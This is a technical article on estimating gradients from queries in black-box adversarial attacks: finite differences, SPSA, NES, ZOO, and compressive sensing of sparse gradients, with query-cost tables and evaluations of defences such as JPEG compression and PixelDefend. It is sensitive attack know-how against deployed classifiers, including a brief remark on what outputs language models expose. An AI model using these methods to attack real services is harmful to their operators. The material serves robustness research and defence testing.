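# Query-efficient gradient estimation for black-box attacks: simultaneous perturbation and the sparsity assumption

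## Attacking a model when only its answers can be seen

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel in an image and returns a probability for each class. In a black-box attack, someone who can submit inputs and read the answers, but cannot see the model's weights, searches for an input that makes the model err. Each input, together with its answer, is a query. Queries take time and often money, and an operator may limit them, so much of the research on black-box attacks since 2017 has aimed to reduce the number needed.

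One large family of attacks uses queries to estimate a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input alter the output fastest. Two ideas from outside machine learning might reduce the number of queries this takes. James Spall's simultaneous perturbation estimator shifts every input value at once instead of one at a time. Compressive sensing recovers a long vector from a few measurements if most of the vector's entries are zero or nearly zero.

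### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too small for a person to notice could switch a neural network's prediction almost at will. They called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". The US standards institute NIST (2025) still uses the term for any sample that stays similar to an original under some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants.

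The measure of distance needs stating. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, and ε for the largest change the attacker may make. Two measures dominate the literature:

- Under an l2 limit, the Euclidean length of x′ − x may not exceed ε. The permitted inputs form an ordinary ball around x, and the attacker can spend the whole allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.
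- Under an l∞ limit ("l-infinity"), no single coordinate may move by more than ε. The permitted inputs form a cube, and every coordinate has its own allowance.

A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it bounds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l∞ limit of 0.05 lets each value change by up to 0.05. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and changing all of them by that much gives a total change with a Euclidean length of nearly 26.

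Theory partly explains why small changes suffice. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights. They proved that, with high probability, one gradient step flips a two-class decision at an l2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of input coordinates the attacker may change. For d = 268,203, that distance is about one five-hundredth of the image's length, times a constant that depends on the architecture. The theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, so it doesn't carry over directly to a trained classifier, but it suggests that high dimension alone accounts for much of this vulnerability.

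### The attack loss and its gradient

To search for an adversarial example the attacker needs a number that rises as the model gets closer to a mistake. This is the attack loss, L. One common choice is the cross-entropy, which the attacker pushes up by driving down the probability p(y|x) that the model gives to the true class y:

L(x) = −log p(y|x)

Another is the margin between the true class and its strongest rival:

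L(x) = max over j ≠ y of log p(j|x) − log p(y|x)

The margin is positive exactly when the model errs. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, since a probability of 0.3 for the true class may or may not be the highest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, reversed the margin's sign because their method minimises. They took logarithms of the probabilities because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, which obscures the differences an attacker wants to see. In a targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong class, the attacker instead raises that class's score above all the others.

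The input gradient, g, is the vector of partial derivatives of L with respect to each input coordinate. (Training a network uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the weights.) For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

so g determines the best small move. Inside an l2 ball it is to go the full distance ε along g, which raises the loss by about ε times the Euclidean length of g. Inside an l∞ ball it is to move every coordinate by ε in the direction of its own derivative's sign, and the gain is about ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

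This approximation fails over longer distances, so strong attacks take several short steps and recompute g each time. The standard procedure is projected gradient ascent. (The literature mostly calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD, after the equivalent problem of minimising −L.) It runs as follows:

1. Compute g at the current input, which at the start is x itself or a random point in the ball.
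2. Turn g into a direction: the vector of its signs for an l∞ limit, or g divided by its length for an l2 limit.
3. Move a fixed step in that direction.
4. If the new point lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. For l∞ this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value; for l2 it means shrinking the total change to length ε. Then return to step 1.

The loss surface has many separate peaks, so a local search may stop at a poor one. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran a pixel-by-pixel local search on the same images from many random seeds, and the runs ended at different perturbations with different objective values. Gradient ascent seems to suffer less from this problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial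 Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of several small images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the peaks lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks.

Only step 1 requires knowledge of the model. An attacker who has the weights can use backpropagation to get all d partial derivatives with an amount of computation comparable to computing the loss once. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate g from the model's answers.

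### What one query returns

How hard that is depends on what the model returns. With score access, the model returns class probabilities or other numerical scores, so one query gives the value of L at one point, and two nearby queries give a slope. Many services return scores only for the top few classes, but these are enough to compute the cross-entropy as long as the true class stays among them. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for top-few scores, although they consider this the most likely setting for attacks on deployed classifiers.

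With label-only access, the attacker sees the model's decision but no scores. If the attacker will accept any mistake, each query yields one bit, which is whether the model is still right. Nearby queries also rarely reveal a slope, because a tiny change to the input almost never changes the label, so the difference between two answers is nearly always zero. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) got round this by adding random noise to the current image and measuring how often the noisy copies received the label they wanted. That share varies gradually and can stand in for a score, but they used 50 copies for each value.

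When a language model returns only sampled text, each query gives one random draw from the model's distribution. The attacker has to estimate a probability p by repeating the query N times and counting, which gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) drew up to 16 samples per prompt, enough for a statistical test that needs only a rough ranking of probabilities. Estimating a slope takes far more samples. If two probabilities near one half differ by 0.001, an attacker needs about 500,000 samples at each point just to bring the standard error of the estimated difference down to 0.001.

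Closed models increasingly return only their answers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text), and that Google's Gemini Pro models stopped returning them with version 3.0.

The meaning of a claim that a model is robust to black-box attacks depends on how much access "black-box" includes. Research on attacks generally counts access to scores as black-box, and NIST divides black-box attacks into "score-based" and "decision-based" ones. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a proposal on access for outside evaluators, classes log-probabilities as grey-box access and uses "black-box" only for querying a model and observing its outputs. A model that withstands black-box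 attacks in this narrower sense may still be vulnerable to an attacker who sees scores.

### Finite differences and their price

With score access, the textbook way to estimate g is to nudge one coordinate and watch the loss. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let h be a small step. Taylor's theorem gives

L(x + h eᵢ) = L(x) + h gᵢ + (h²/2) Lᵢᵢ + …

where Lᵢᵢ is the second derivative along coordinate i. Subtracting L(x) and dividing by h leaves the one-sided estimate:

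gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x)] / h

Its error is about (h/2) Lᵢᵢ, proportional to h. Stepping both ways cancels the second-derivative term, and the two-sided estimate has an error proportional to h²:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h eᵢ) − L(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h

The attacker can't make the step size h arbitrarily small, because dividing by h also magnifies any rounding or noise in the answers. Below some h, this error is larger than the slope.

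The one-sided estimate needs L(x) once and one further query per coordinate, d + 1 in all. The two-sided estimate needs 2d.

| Input size | Dimension d | One-sided queries | Two-sided queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,144 |
| 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 12,289 | 24,576 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 150,529 | 301,056 |
| 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 |

The bottom row is Inception v3, an image classifier that was the usual target in early work. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) give the one-sided figure for it in *Prior Convictions*, and Chen and colleagues give the two-sided one. At 20 milliseconds per answer, the two-sided estimate takes about three hours. At $2.40 per thousand queries, which Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial image classifier in 2018, even the one-sided estimate costs around $640. Each estimate produces only one gradient, and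 projected gradient ascent needs a new one at every step, so a hundred two-sided steps would take more than 53 million queries.

### From ZOO to random directions

Chen and colleagues made coordinate-wise differences practical by estimating only part of the gradient before each update. Their attack, ZOO (for "zeroth order optimization", meaning optimisation from function values alone), picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates each derivative with two queries, updates those coordinates and picks again. Each update takes 256 queries instead of half a million.

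Chen and colleagues added shortcuts for large images. The attack first looks for a coarse perturbation on a 32 × 32 grid, enlarged to fit the image, which cuts the number of unknowns to 3,072. When progress stalls, it moves to a finer grid and favours regions where earlier steps changed the pixels most. These shortcuts are based on the assumptions that a useful perturbation can be blocky and that some regions matter more than others. They warn that a grid that is too coarse may contain no successful attack.

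A year later, Ilyas and colleagues estimated the gradient by shifting the whole image along random directions and averaging the results, rather than working coordinate by coordinate. They reported that their method, called NES after the "natural evolution strategies" it borrows from, needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than coordinate-wise estimation.

People who test defences also use these methods to check for gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), recounts how several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 turned out to depend on gradient masking and were broken shortly after acceptance. If a defence inserts an operation that backpropagation can't pass through, the loss still changes with the input, and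 a query attack, which doesn't use backpropagation, can estimate the slope by finite differences. A query attack that succeeds where a white-box attack (one that uses the weights) has failed is therefore a strong hint of masking. A failed query attack is weaker evidence against masking, since a defence can also flatten the loss itself.

The number of queries an attacker or tester needs depends on how many linear equations it takes to determine the gradient g. Each finite difference, along a coordinate or any other direction, supplies one equation in the d unknown entries of g. With fewer than d equations, infinitely many gradients fit the model's answers equally well, so using fewer queries means either accepting a rough estimate or knowing something about g beforehand. For example, neighbouring pixels may have similar derivatives, or the gradient may barely change from one step to the next.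 Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry built an attack on those two regularities. They set aside a third possibility, that most of g's entries are close to zero, as compressive sensing would require, because they knew of no evidence that loss gradients have this structure.

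## Spall's simultaneous perturbation estimator

An attacker can get a rough estimate of g from two queries, however many coordinates the input has. *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) introduced this method for minimising a function when every measurement of it is noisy. Timing a city's traffic lights is one such problem, since testing a set of timings means running it on the streets. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) reported that changing all the timings at once, instead of one signal at a time, cut the search from years or decades to several months.

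### Two queries for every derivative

Draw a Rademacher vector Δ, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and query the model at x + hΔ and x − hΔ. The simultaneous perturbation (SP) estimate of the i-th derivative is

ĝᵢ = [L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ)] / (2hΔᵢ)

All d estimates share the same numerator, so two queries are enough for the whole vector. Dividing by +1 or −1 is the same as multiplying by it, so ĝ is the measured slope along Δ multiplied by Δ.

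A Taylor expansion shows why such a crude estimate is right on average. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, and let T(Δ) be the sum of LⱼₖₗΔⱼΔₖΔₗ over all triples of coordinates, where Lⱼₖₗ is a third derivative. Then

L(x ± hΔ) = L(x) ± h(g · Δ) + (h²/2) ΔᵀHΔ ± (h³/6) T(Δ) + …

Subtracting one expansion from the other removes L(x) and the curvature term. Dividing by 2hΔᵢ leaves

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + Σ gⱼΔⱼΔᵢ + (h²/6) T(Δ)Δᵢ + …

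where the sum runs over every j other than i. That sum is crosstalk: the slopes of all the other coordinates leak into the estimate for coordinate i. But ΔⱼΔᵢ is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the crosstalk averages to zero over random draws of Δ. Most of the last term averages out in the same way, except where the signs pair off, and this leaves a bias of

(h²/6)(Lᵢᵢᵢ + 3 Σ Lᵢⱼⱼ)

Two-sided coordinate differences have a bias of (h²/6)Lᵢᵢᵢ. The SP bias also shrinks in proportion to h², but it contains a sum of d third derivatives instead of just one, so it may require a smaller h. The attacker can usually use a smaller h if the query results have no noise beyond rounding error.

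### Four coordinates by hand

For example, the loss L = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₄ has gradient (3, −1, 0, 2) everywhere. With h = 0.01 and Δ = (+1, +1, −1, +1), the losses at x + hΔ and x − hΔ differ by 0.08, and dividing by 2h gives a slope of 4. Dividing this slope by each entry of Δ gives the estimate (4, 4, −4, 4). Its second entry has the wrong sign, and its third entry is −4 although x₃ does not affect the loss.

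A sign vector and its negative give the same estimate, so the sixteen possible draws produce eight cases:

| Δ | Slope along Δ | Estimate ĝ |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | 4 | (4, 4, 4, 4) |
| (+, +, +, −) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (+, +, −, +) | 4 | (4, 4, −4, 4) |
| (+, +, −, −) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (+, −, +, +) | 6 | (6, −6, 6, 6) |
| (+, −, +, −) | 2 | (2, −2, 2, −2) |
| (+, −, −, +) | 6 | (6, −6, −6, 6) |
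| (+, −, −, −) | 2 | (2, −2, −2, −2) |

The eight estimates average to exactly (3, −1, 0, 2), although none is close to it. All entries of any one estimate have the same absolute value, so a single estimate can't show which coordinates matter.

Four of the eight cases are enough to recover g exactly. The sign vectors (+, +, +, +), (+, +, −, −), (+, −, +, −) and (+, −, −, +) are orthogonal, so their four estimates average to g. This takes eight queries, the same 2d that coordinate differences need. Simultaneous perturbation therefore saves queries only if the attacker stops early and uses the average of the estimates made so far.

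### The price of stopping early

The error of an early estimate is easy to calculate. For small h, ĝ = (g · Δ)Δ, and since Δ has squared length d, the squared length of ĝ is d(g · Δ)². The average of (g · Δ)² is ‖g‖², because the cross terms cancel. So ĝ has an average squared length of d‖g‖², and subtracting the ‖g‖² that belongs to its mean gives

average of ‖ĝ − g‖² = (d − 1)‖g‖²

In the example, ‖g‖² is 14 and the average squared error is 3 × 14 = 42. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, derive the same value in a more general setting and prove that no distribution of random directions gives a smaller average squared error if the estimate is right on average.

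Averaging over q independent directions divides the squared error by q. What an attacker mostly cares about is whether the result points the right way, which the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g measures: it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A short step of fixed Euclidean length along ĝ raises the loss by the cosine times the most that any step of that length could. Since ĝ is g plus an error of squared length (d − 1)‖g‖²/q, mostly at right angles to g,

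cosine ≈ √(q / (q + d − 1)) ≈ √(q/d) when q is much smaller than d

For Inception v3, with d = 268,203, this gives:

| Directions q | Queries 2q | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 89,401 | 178,802 | 0.50 |
| 268,203 | 536,406 | 0.71 |

With 100 queries, the estimated direction is about 89.2 degrees away from the true gradient. The bottom row uses as many queries as a full set of two-sided coordinate differences, which would give a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with the true gradient. Random directions do worse because they are drawn independently and overlap, which wastes many queries when q is near d.

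### Spall's claim that two measurements can replace 2d

Given these errors, Spall's main claim is surprising. His optimisation method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), takes a step along each new estimate:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − aₖĝₖ

An attacker who wants to raise the loss reverses the sign. The step size aₖ and the perturbation size h both shrink as k grows. *Non-Bernoulli Perturbation Distributions for Small Samples in Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, 2014) gives the standard exponents, with aₖ falling roughly as k^(−0.602) and h as k^(−0.101). By the hundredth step, aₖ is about a sixteenth of its starting value. Spall argued that under fairly general conditions SPSA reaches the same accuracy as coordinate differences in the same number of steps, using 1/d as many measurements.

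Spall's example is a simulated wastewater plant controlled by a neural network with 412 weights. After 80 steps, SPSA and coordinate differences had reached similar losses, but SPSA had used 160 measurements and coordinate differences had used 65,920.

The SP estimate uses fewer measurements without adding noise to any coordinate. Suppose every measurement carries independent noise with variance σ². A two-sided difference along one coordinate then has a noise variance of σ²/(2h²), and covering all the coordinates takes 2d measurements. The SP estimate has the same noise variance in every coordinate after only two measurements. Its only extra error is the crosstalk, whose variance in coordinate i is ‖g‖² − gᵢ². Near a minimum, g and the crosstalk approach zero while the noise remains, so two measurements are about as good as 2d. Further away, the crosstalk matters less the more small steps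 the method takes, because each step draws new signs and the errors cancel over the run. Spall concluded that SPSA is most effective when the measurements are noisy.

A short attack on a classifier that returns precise scores meets few of these conditions:

- Noise has to swamp the signal. The loss typically changes by h‖g‖ when the input moves by hΔ, and the argument needs σ to be much larger than that. A deterministic classifier has no noise except rounding.
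- The gradient has to vanish at the end of the search. An attack stops as soon as the label flips, or else it runs into the wall of the permitted ball, where the loss is usually still rising. The crosstalk never dies away.
- The claim is asymptotic, and it assumes decaying steps. Attacks take tens or hundreds of steps, often of constant size.
- The loss has to be several times differentiable near the solution. Many networks are built from piecewise-linear units and have kinks, though this is probably the least serious of the four problems.

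Without noise, the d-fold saving can disappear. Suppose the loss curves downwards equally in all directions, with curvature ℓ. A step aĝ gains a‖g‖² on average and loses (a²/2)ℓd‖g‖² to curvature, because the squared length of ĝ averages d‖g‖². The best step size is 1/(ℓd), which gains one d-th of what the best exact-gradient step would. An SP attacker therefore needs d times as many steps at two queries each, or 2d queries in total, the same number that coordinate differences need for one gradient. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion for Gaussian and spherical directions in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. They find that matching the accuracy of coordinate differences takes at least about d random directions, and they see no theoretical or practical advantage in random directions for standard methods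 such as line search.

That verdict is a bit too harsh for attacks, for two reasons. First, if the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, the penalty is roughly the sum of the curvatures over all directions divided by the largest one, which can be far smaller than d. Second, an attacker doesn't need to reach the maximum. On Inception v3, coordinate differences take half a million queries before a full gradient step is possible, whereas an SP attacker starts moving after two. As long as the gradient stays roughly constant, small SP steps add up to one average over all the directions tried so far, so after 10,000 queries the total displacement has a cosine of about 0.14 with g. If that is enough to flip the label, the attack succeeds with a fraction of the queries needed for a single full gradient.

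Gerencsér and Vágó (2000), in *SPSA in noise free optimization*, proved that without noise, SPSA with a small enough constant step converges geometrically, meaning that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. In their runs on quadratic functions with 20 and 50 variables, SPSA converged faster than they would expect of exact gradient descent at the same small step size, 0.01 or 0.005. Exact gradient descent stays stable at much larger steps, so the comparison doesn't show that randomness helps against gradient descent with a well-tuned step.

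### Which random directions to use

Spall's convergence proof requires the entries of Δ to be independent and symmetric about zero. The average of 1/|Δᵢ| must also be finite, because the estimator divides by Δᵢ. This excludes the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on an interval around zero, which produce tiny values often enough to make that average infinite.

Random signs satisfy the condition, and Sadegh and Spall (1997) showed in *Optimal random perturbations for stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* that these signs also minimise the mean squared error of the final answer. Part of the reason is that dividing by Δᵢ multiplies the noise variance by the average of 1/Δᵢ². If Δᵢ² averages 1, this factor is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when Δᵢ is always +1 or −1.

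This optimality is asymptotic, and Cao looked for exceptions in short runs, using a uniform distribution with a gap around zero. In the main test, a two-variable quadratic, the gapped distribution gave a smaller error than random signs after one, five and ten steps. However, Cao had given it a step size about eleven times smaller, so it hardly moved, while the random-sign search moved erratically because of noise. Its squared distance from the minimum fell only from 0.18 to 0.179 in ten steps. After 1,000 steps, the gapped distribution's error was 0.140, against 0.042 for random signs.

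The choice of distribution matters even less for attacks. The NES attack draws a vector u of normally distributed entries and multiplies the measured slope by u, whereas Spall's estimator divides the slope by each entry. The two operations are the same for random signs but not for Gaussian entries, so Spall's ban on the normal distribution doesn't apply to NES. Gaussian vectors are slightly worse than random signs by Ma and Huang's criterion because they vary in length. Their mean squared error is (d + 1)‖g‖², compared with (d − 1)‖g‖² for random signs. At d = 268,203 the difference is less than a thousandth of one per cent.

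Under their mean squared error criterion, any random direction of fixed length achieves the minimum error. This includes a single coordinate chosen at random, with the estimate scaled up to match, so shifting every pixel at once is no better by this measure than shifting one.

Under an l∞ limit, simultaneous perturbation is much better than measuring one coordinate at a time, because the attacker gains nothing from coordinates left unmoved. Suppose all the derivatives of a 268,203-dimensional gradient are equally large and the attacker measures 5,000 slopes. Measuring along single coordinates reveals 5,000 signs, or 1.9 per cent of them, and yields 1.9 per cent of the greatest possible gain. Measuring along random sign vectors gives an estimated sign for every coordinate, and each estimate is right about 55 per cent of the time. Right signs outnumber wrong ones by about 11 per cent of the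 total, so the attacker gets about 11 per cent of the greatest possible gain.

### Fewer queries per direction

Spall also proposed a one-measurement version, L(x + hΔ)/(hΔᵢ). *SPSA Algorithms with Measurement Reuse* (Abdulla and Bhatnagar, 2006) shows that its expansion contains an extra term, L(x)/(hΔᵢ), which averages to zero but can be large. If the loss in the four-coordinate example starts at 2, the single measurement for Δ = (+1, +1, −1, +1) is 2.04. Dividing by h = 0.01 gives 204, of which 200 comes from the extra term and only 4 from the slope. Spall found that the two-measurement version usually needs fewer measurements overall, and he recommended the one-measurement version mainly for systems that change too quickly for two measurements to be comparable.

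Abdulla and Bhatnagar remove most of the unwanted term by subtracting the measurement from the previous step, which requires no new query. An attacker who tries many directions from the same point can more simply query L(x) once and subtract it from every other answer, so q directions need q + 1 queries instead of 2q. The curvature term no longer cancels within each pair, but it still averages to zero over random signs, so it adds variance but not bias. With precise scores and a small h, 100 queries cover 99 directions instead of 50 and raise the cosine from 0.014 to 0.019.

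### SPSA as a test of defences

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned SPSA into an attack and used it to check published defences for gradient masking. The attack runs projected gradient ascent on the margin loss under an l∞ limit, replacing the true gradient with SP estimates averaged over a batch of random sign vectors. Perturbation limits below are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

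The first target was JPEG compression applied to images before classification. This step blocks backpropagation, and the earlier evaluation had used adversarial examples built for the undefended model. On ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 2, the defended model kept 15 per cent accuracy against such examples. An SPSA attack that queried the compression step and the classifier together reduced accuracy to zero.

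PixelDefend is a more elaborate defence. It uses a generative model to make each input more like the training images, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through this long optimisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, with a limit of 8, its accuracy fell from 75 per cent under the strongest earlier attack to 10 per cent under SPSA. Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images, so the second figure is approximate, but sampling error can't explain a drop of that size.

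Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, remained effective against SPSA. The network kept 51 per cent accuracy under SPSA and 47 per cent under projected gradient descent with the true gradient, and SPSA succeeded while the gradient attack failed on only 0.2 per cent of images. If the network's gradients are not masked, an estimate of g should do slightly worse than g itself, as it did here. Against the other two defences, SPSA did far better than the earlier attacks, which is a characteristic sign of gradient masking.

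These experiments don't show that SPSA needs few queries, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that it does. Uesato and colleagues chose their settings for reliability, with 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps. At two queries per direction, that allows about 1.6 million queries per image, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, one step used 16,384 queries, while a complete two-sided gradient takes 6,144. The SPSA estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the true gradient, so coordinate differences would have been more accurate with fewer queries.

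In a separate comparison they attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier on 100 images, with up to 300 steps and various batch sizes. The classifier normally gets 75 per cent right, and the attacks left it with the following accuracy:

| Directions per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

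SPSA and NES perform indistinguishably, as expected from the tiny difference in their mean squared errors. ZOO performs much worse, but it ran without its shortcuts for large images.

### Why a better formula doesn't help

Both SPSA and NES simply average their estimates, which looks wasteful when one could solve the linear equations that the slopes supply. Stack k directions, each scaled to a length of about 1, as the rows of a matrix A, and let y = Ag be the measured slopes. When k is smaller than d, the standard choice among the many solutions is the shortest, known as the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Up to an overall scale, the two estimates are

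averaging (NES): Aᵀy

least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between these two estimates' inner products with g, and concluded that the methods are essentially equivalent when k is much smaller than d.

The conclusion is right, but the paper's numbers don't establish it. For d = 300,000 and 100 queries, its bound on the difference is 5/4 of ‖g‖². The inner product of the least-squares estimate with g is the squared length of g's projection onto the span of the directions tried, so it can't exceed ‖g‖², and the inner product for NES can't be negative. Least squares therefore can't lead by more than ‖g‖², whatever the directions, so the bound adds no information. For 10 queries, the difference could in principle exceed the bound of half of ‖g‖², but that bound is still about 15,000 times the typical size of the inner products.

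The two formulas nearly agree because random directions in high dimensions are almost orthogonal. The formulas differ only by the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹. The diagonal entries of AAᵀ are close to 1, and the off-diagonal entries are inner products between different random directions, which are typically about 0.002 in magnitude at d = 300,000. So AAᵀ is nearly the identity matrix. By a standard result on random matrices, its eigenvalues for k = 100 lie between about 0.96 and 1.04, so the two inner products agree to within about 4 per cent.

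If the attacker knows nothing about g in advance, no formula does better than least squares. Suppose g is equally likely to point in any direction. The k slopes determine its component within the span of the directions tried. The rest of g is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the best guess for it is zero, which is what the least-squares solution sets it to. On average, this solution captures a share k/d of the squared length of g, which limits its cosine with g to about √(k/d). Choosing each direction based on earlier slopes doesn't help, because all unexplored directions remain equally promising. At d = 268,203, a cosine of 0.5 takes about 67,000 slopes by any method, unless the attacker already knows something that rules out most candidates for g, such as that most of its entries are close to zero.

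## Sparse and nearly sparse gradients, and recovery from few measurements

If only 100 of the 268,203 entries of g are nonzero, an attacker can find all of them from about 1,100 slopes, without knowing beforehand where they are. Averaging the same slopes would give an estimate whose cosine similarity with g is only 0.06. Compressive sensing, the theory behind recovering g from so few slopes, depends on the precise definition of "mostly zero."

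### Sparse and compressible vectors

The support of a vector is the set of positions where its entries are nonzero, and a vector is s-sparse if its support has at most s positions. The best s-term approximation of g, written gₛ, keeps the s entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The remainder, g − gₛ, is called the tail.

Exact sparsity is an idealisation, as Needell and Tropp (2008) point out in *CoSaMP*, and the theory mostly deals with vectors that are close to sparse. Sort the absolute values of the entries from largest to smallest. The vector is compressible if the i-th of them is at most

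R · i^(−1/p)

for some fixed R and some p between 0 and 1. A smaller p means faster decay. At p = 0.5 the entries fall as 1/i², and at p = 0.9 they fall only as i^(−1.11). A compressible gradient may have no zero entries at all, and its large entries may sit in different places at different inputs.

### Three properties that resemble sparsity

A gradient can lie in a low-dimensional subspace without being sparse. If a loss depended only on an image's average brightness, its gradient would always be a multiple of one fixed vector, yet every pixel would have the same nonzero derivative. Borkar, Dwaracherla and Sahasrabudhe (2015), in *Gradient Estimation with Simultaneous Perturbation and Compressive Sensing*, treat the two properties as more or less the same. One of their test functions is xᵀMMᵀx, where M has 25,000 rows, three columns and, by their description, three nonzero entries in each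 row. The gradient, 2MMᵀx, always lies in the three-dimensional space that M's columns span, but typically none of its 25,000 entries is zero. Someone who knew that space could find the gradient from three slopes, but knowing only that the space exists would not let them use sparse recovery in the original coordinates.

An attack that changes few pixels doesn't need a sparse gradient either. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) raised one ImageNet classifier's error rate to 98.2 per cent by altering 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels. The method searches randomly over positions and colours and never estimates a gradient. It also sets each chosen pixel to an extreme colour, and the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the effect of such a large change. The number of pixels is a limit the attacker accepts, so we can infer little about g from it.

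Finally, a gradient may be sparse only in another basis. Wavelets, for example, describe an image as a sum of localised patterns of different sizes. A gradient that varies smoothly across the image can have few zero entries but still have only a few large wavelet coefficients. If g = Ψα, where the columns of Ψ are the wavelets and α is sparse, the attacker can use compressive sensing to recover α and then convert it back to g. Random measurements work about as well for any fixed orthonormal basis, so the attacker can choose the basis after making the queries. Assuming sparsity is only meaningful for a particular basis, because every nonzero vector is 1-sparse in a basis that contains its own direction.

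### Why random measurements work

Compressive sensing starts from m weighted sums of the d unknown entries of g, written y = Ag, with m smaller than d. The slopes along random sign vectors are such sums, apart from errors due to rounding and curvature. Here each row of A is a sign vector divided by √m, so every column of A has length 1.

Measuring coordinates one at a time would find too few of the nonzero entries to recover the gradient. If 100 of the 268,203 entries are nonzero, measuring 790 random coordinates would find 0.3 nonzero entries on average. A perturbation along a random sign vector changes every coordinate, so each slope depends on all the nonzero entries.

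For recovery to be possible at all, two different s-sparse vectors must never give the same measurements. Their difference can have up to 2s nonzero entries, so A must not send any nonzero 2s-sparse vector to zero, and this takes at least 2s measurements. Needell and Tropp note that some matrices achieve this minimum but send certain pairs of sparse vectors to almost identical measurements, so that small errors ruin the result. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, keeps sparse vectors apart:

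(1 − δᵣ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δᵣ)‖v‖² for every r-sparse v

The restricted isometry constant δᵣ is the smallest number for which this holds. If δ₂ₛ is well below 1, A roughly preserves the distance between any two s-sparse vectors.

Random signs satisfy this condition with high probability. For one fixed v, the squared slope along a random sign vector averages ‖v‖², and ‖Av‖² is the mean of m such squares. The chance that this mean differs from ‖v‖² by more than a given fraction shrinks exponentially as m grows. But the matrix must satisfy the condition for every possible support, and there are about 10³⁸⁵ ways to choose 100 positions from 268,203. The failure probability summed over all supports can still be small once m is a modest multiple of the logarithm of their number, which is roughly s log(d/s) and is the source of the logarithm in the theory.

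The guarantee is only probabilistic. Needell and Tropp knew of no explicit matrix that does comparably well, and checking whether a given matrix has the property is computationally hard.

### Choosing the right solution

A small example shows how recovery works. Let g = (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0), and suppose that an attacker has measured six slopes:

| Direction | Slope |
|---|---|
| (−, −, +, −, −, +, +, −) | 7 |
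| (−, −, −, +, −, −, −, +) | −7 |
| (+, +, +, −, +, +, −, +) | 7 |
| (+, −, +, +, +, −, +, −) | 3 |
| (−, −, −, −, +, +, +, +) | −3 |
| (−, −, −, +, +, +, +, −) | −3 |

Six equations leave infinitely many candidates for eight unknowns. The shortest of them, the least-squares solution, is about

(0.75, −0.81, 4.19, −0.88, 0.06, 1.94, −0.88, −0.88)

It fits all six slopes but has no zeros. The attacker wants the candidate with the fewest nonzero entries. Searching for it directly means trying one support after another, which is easy with eight coordinates but impossible when there are 10³⁸⁵ supports.

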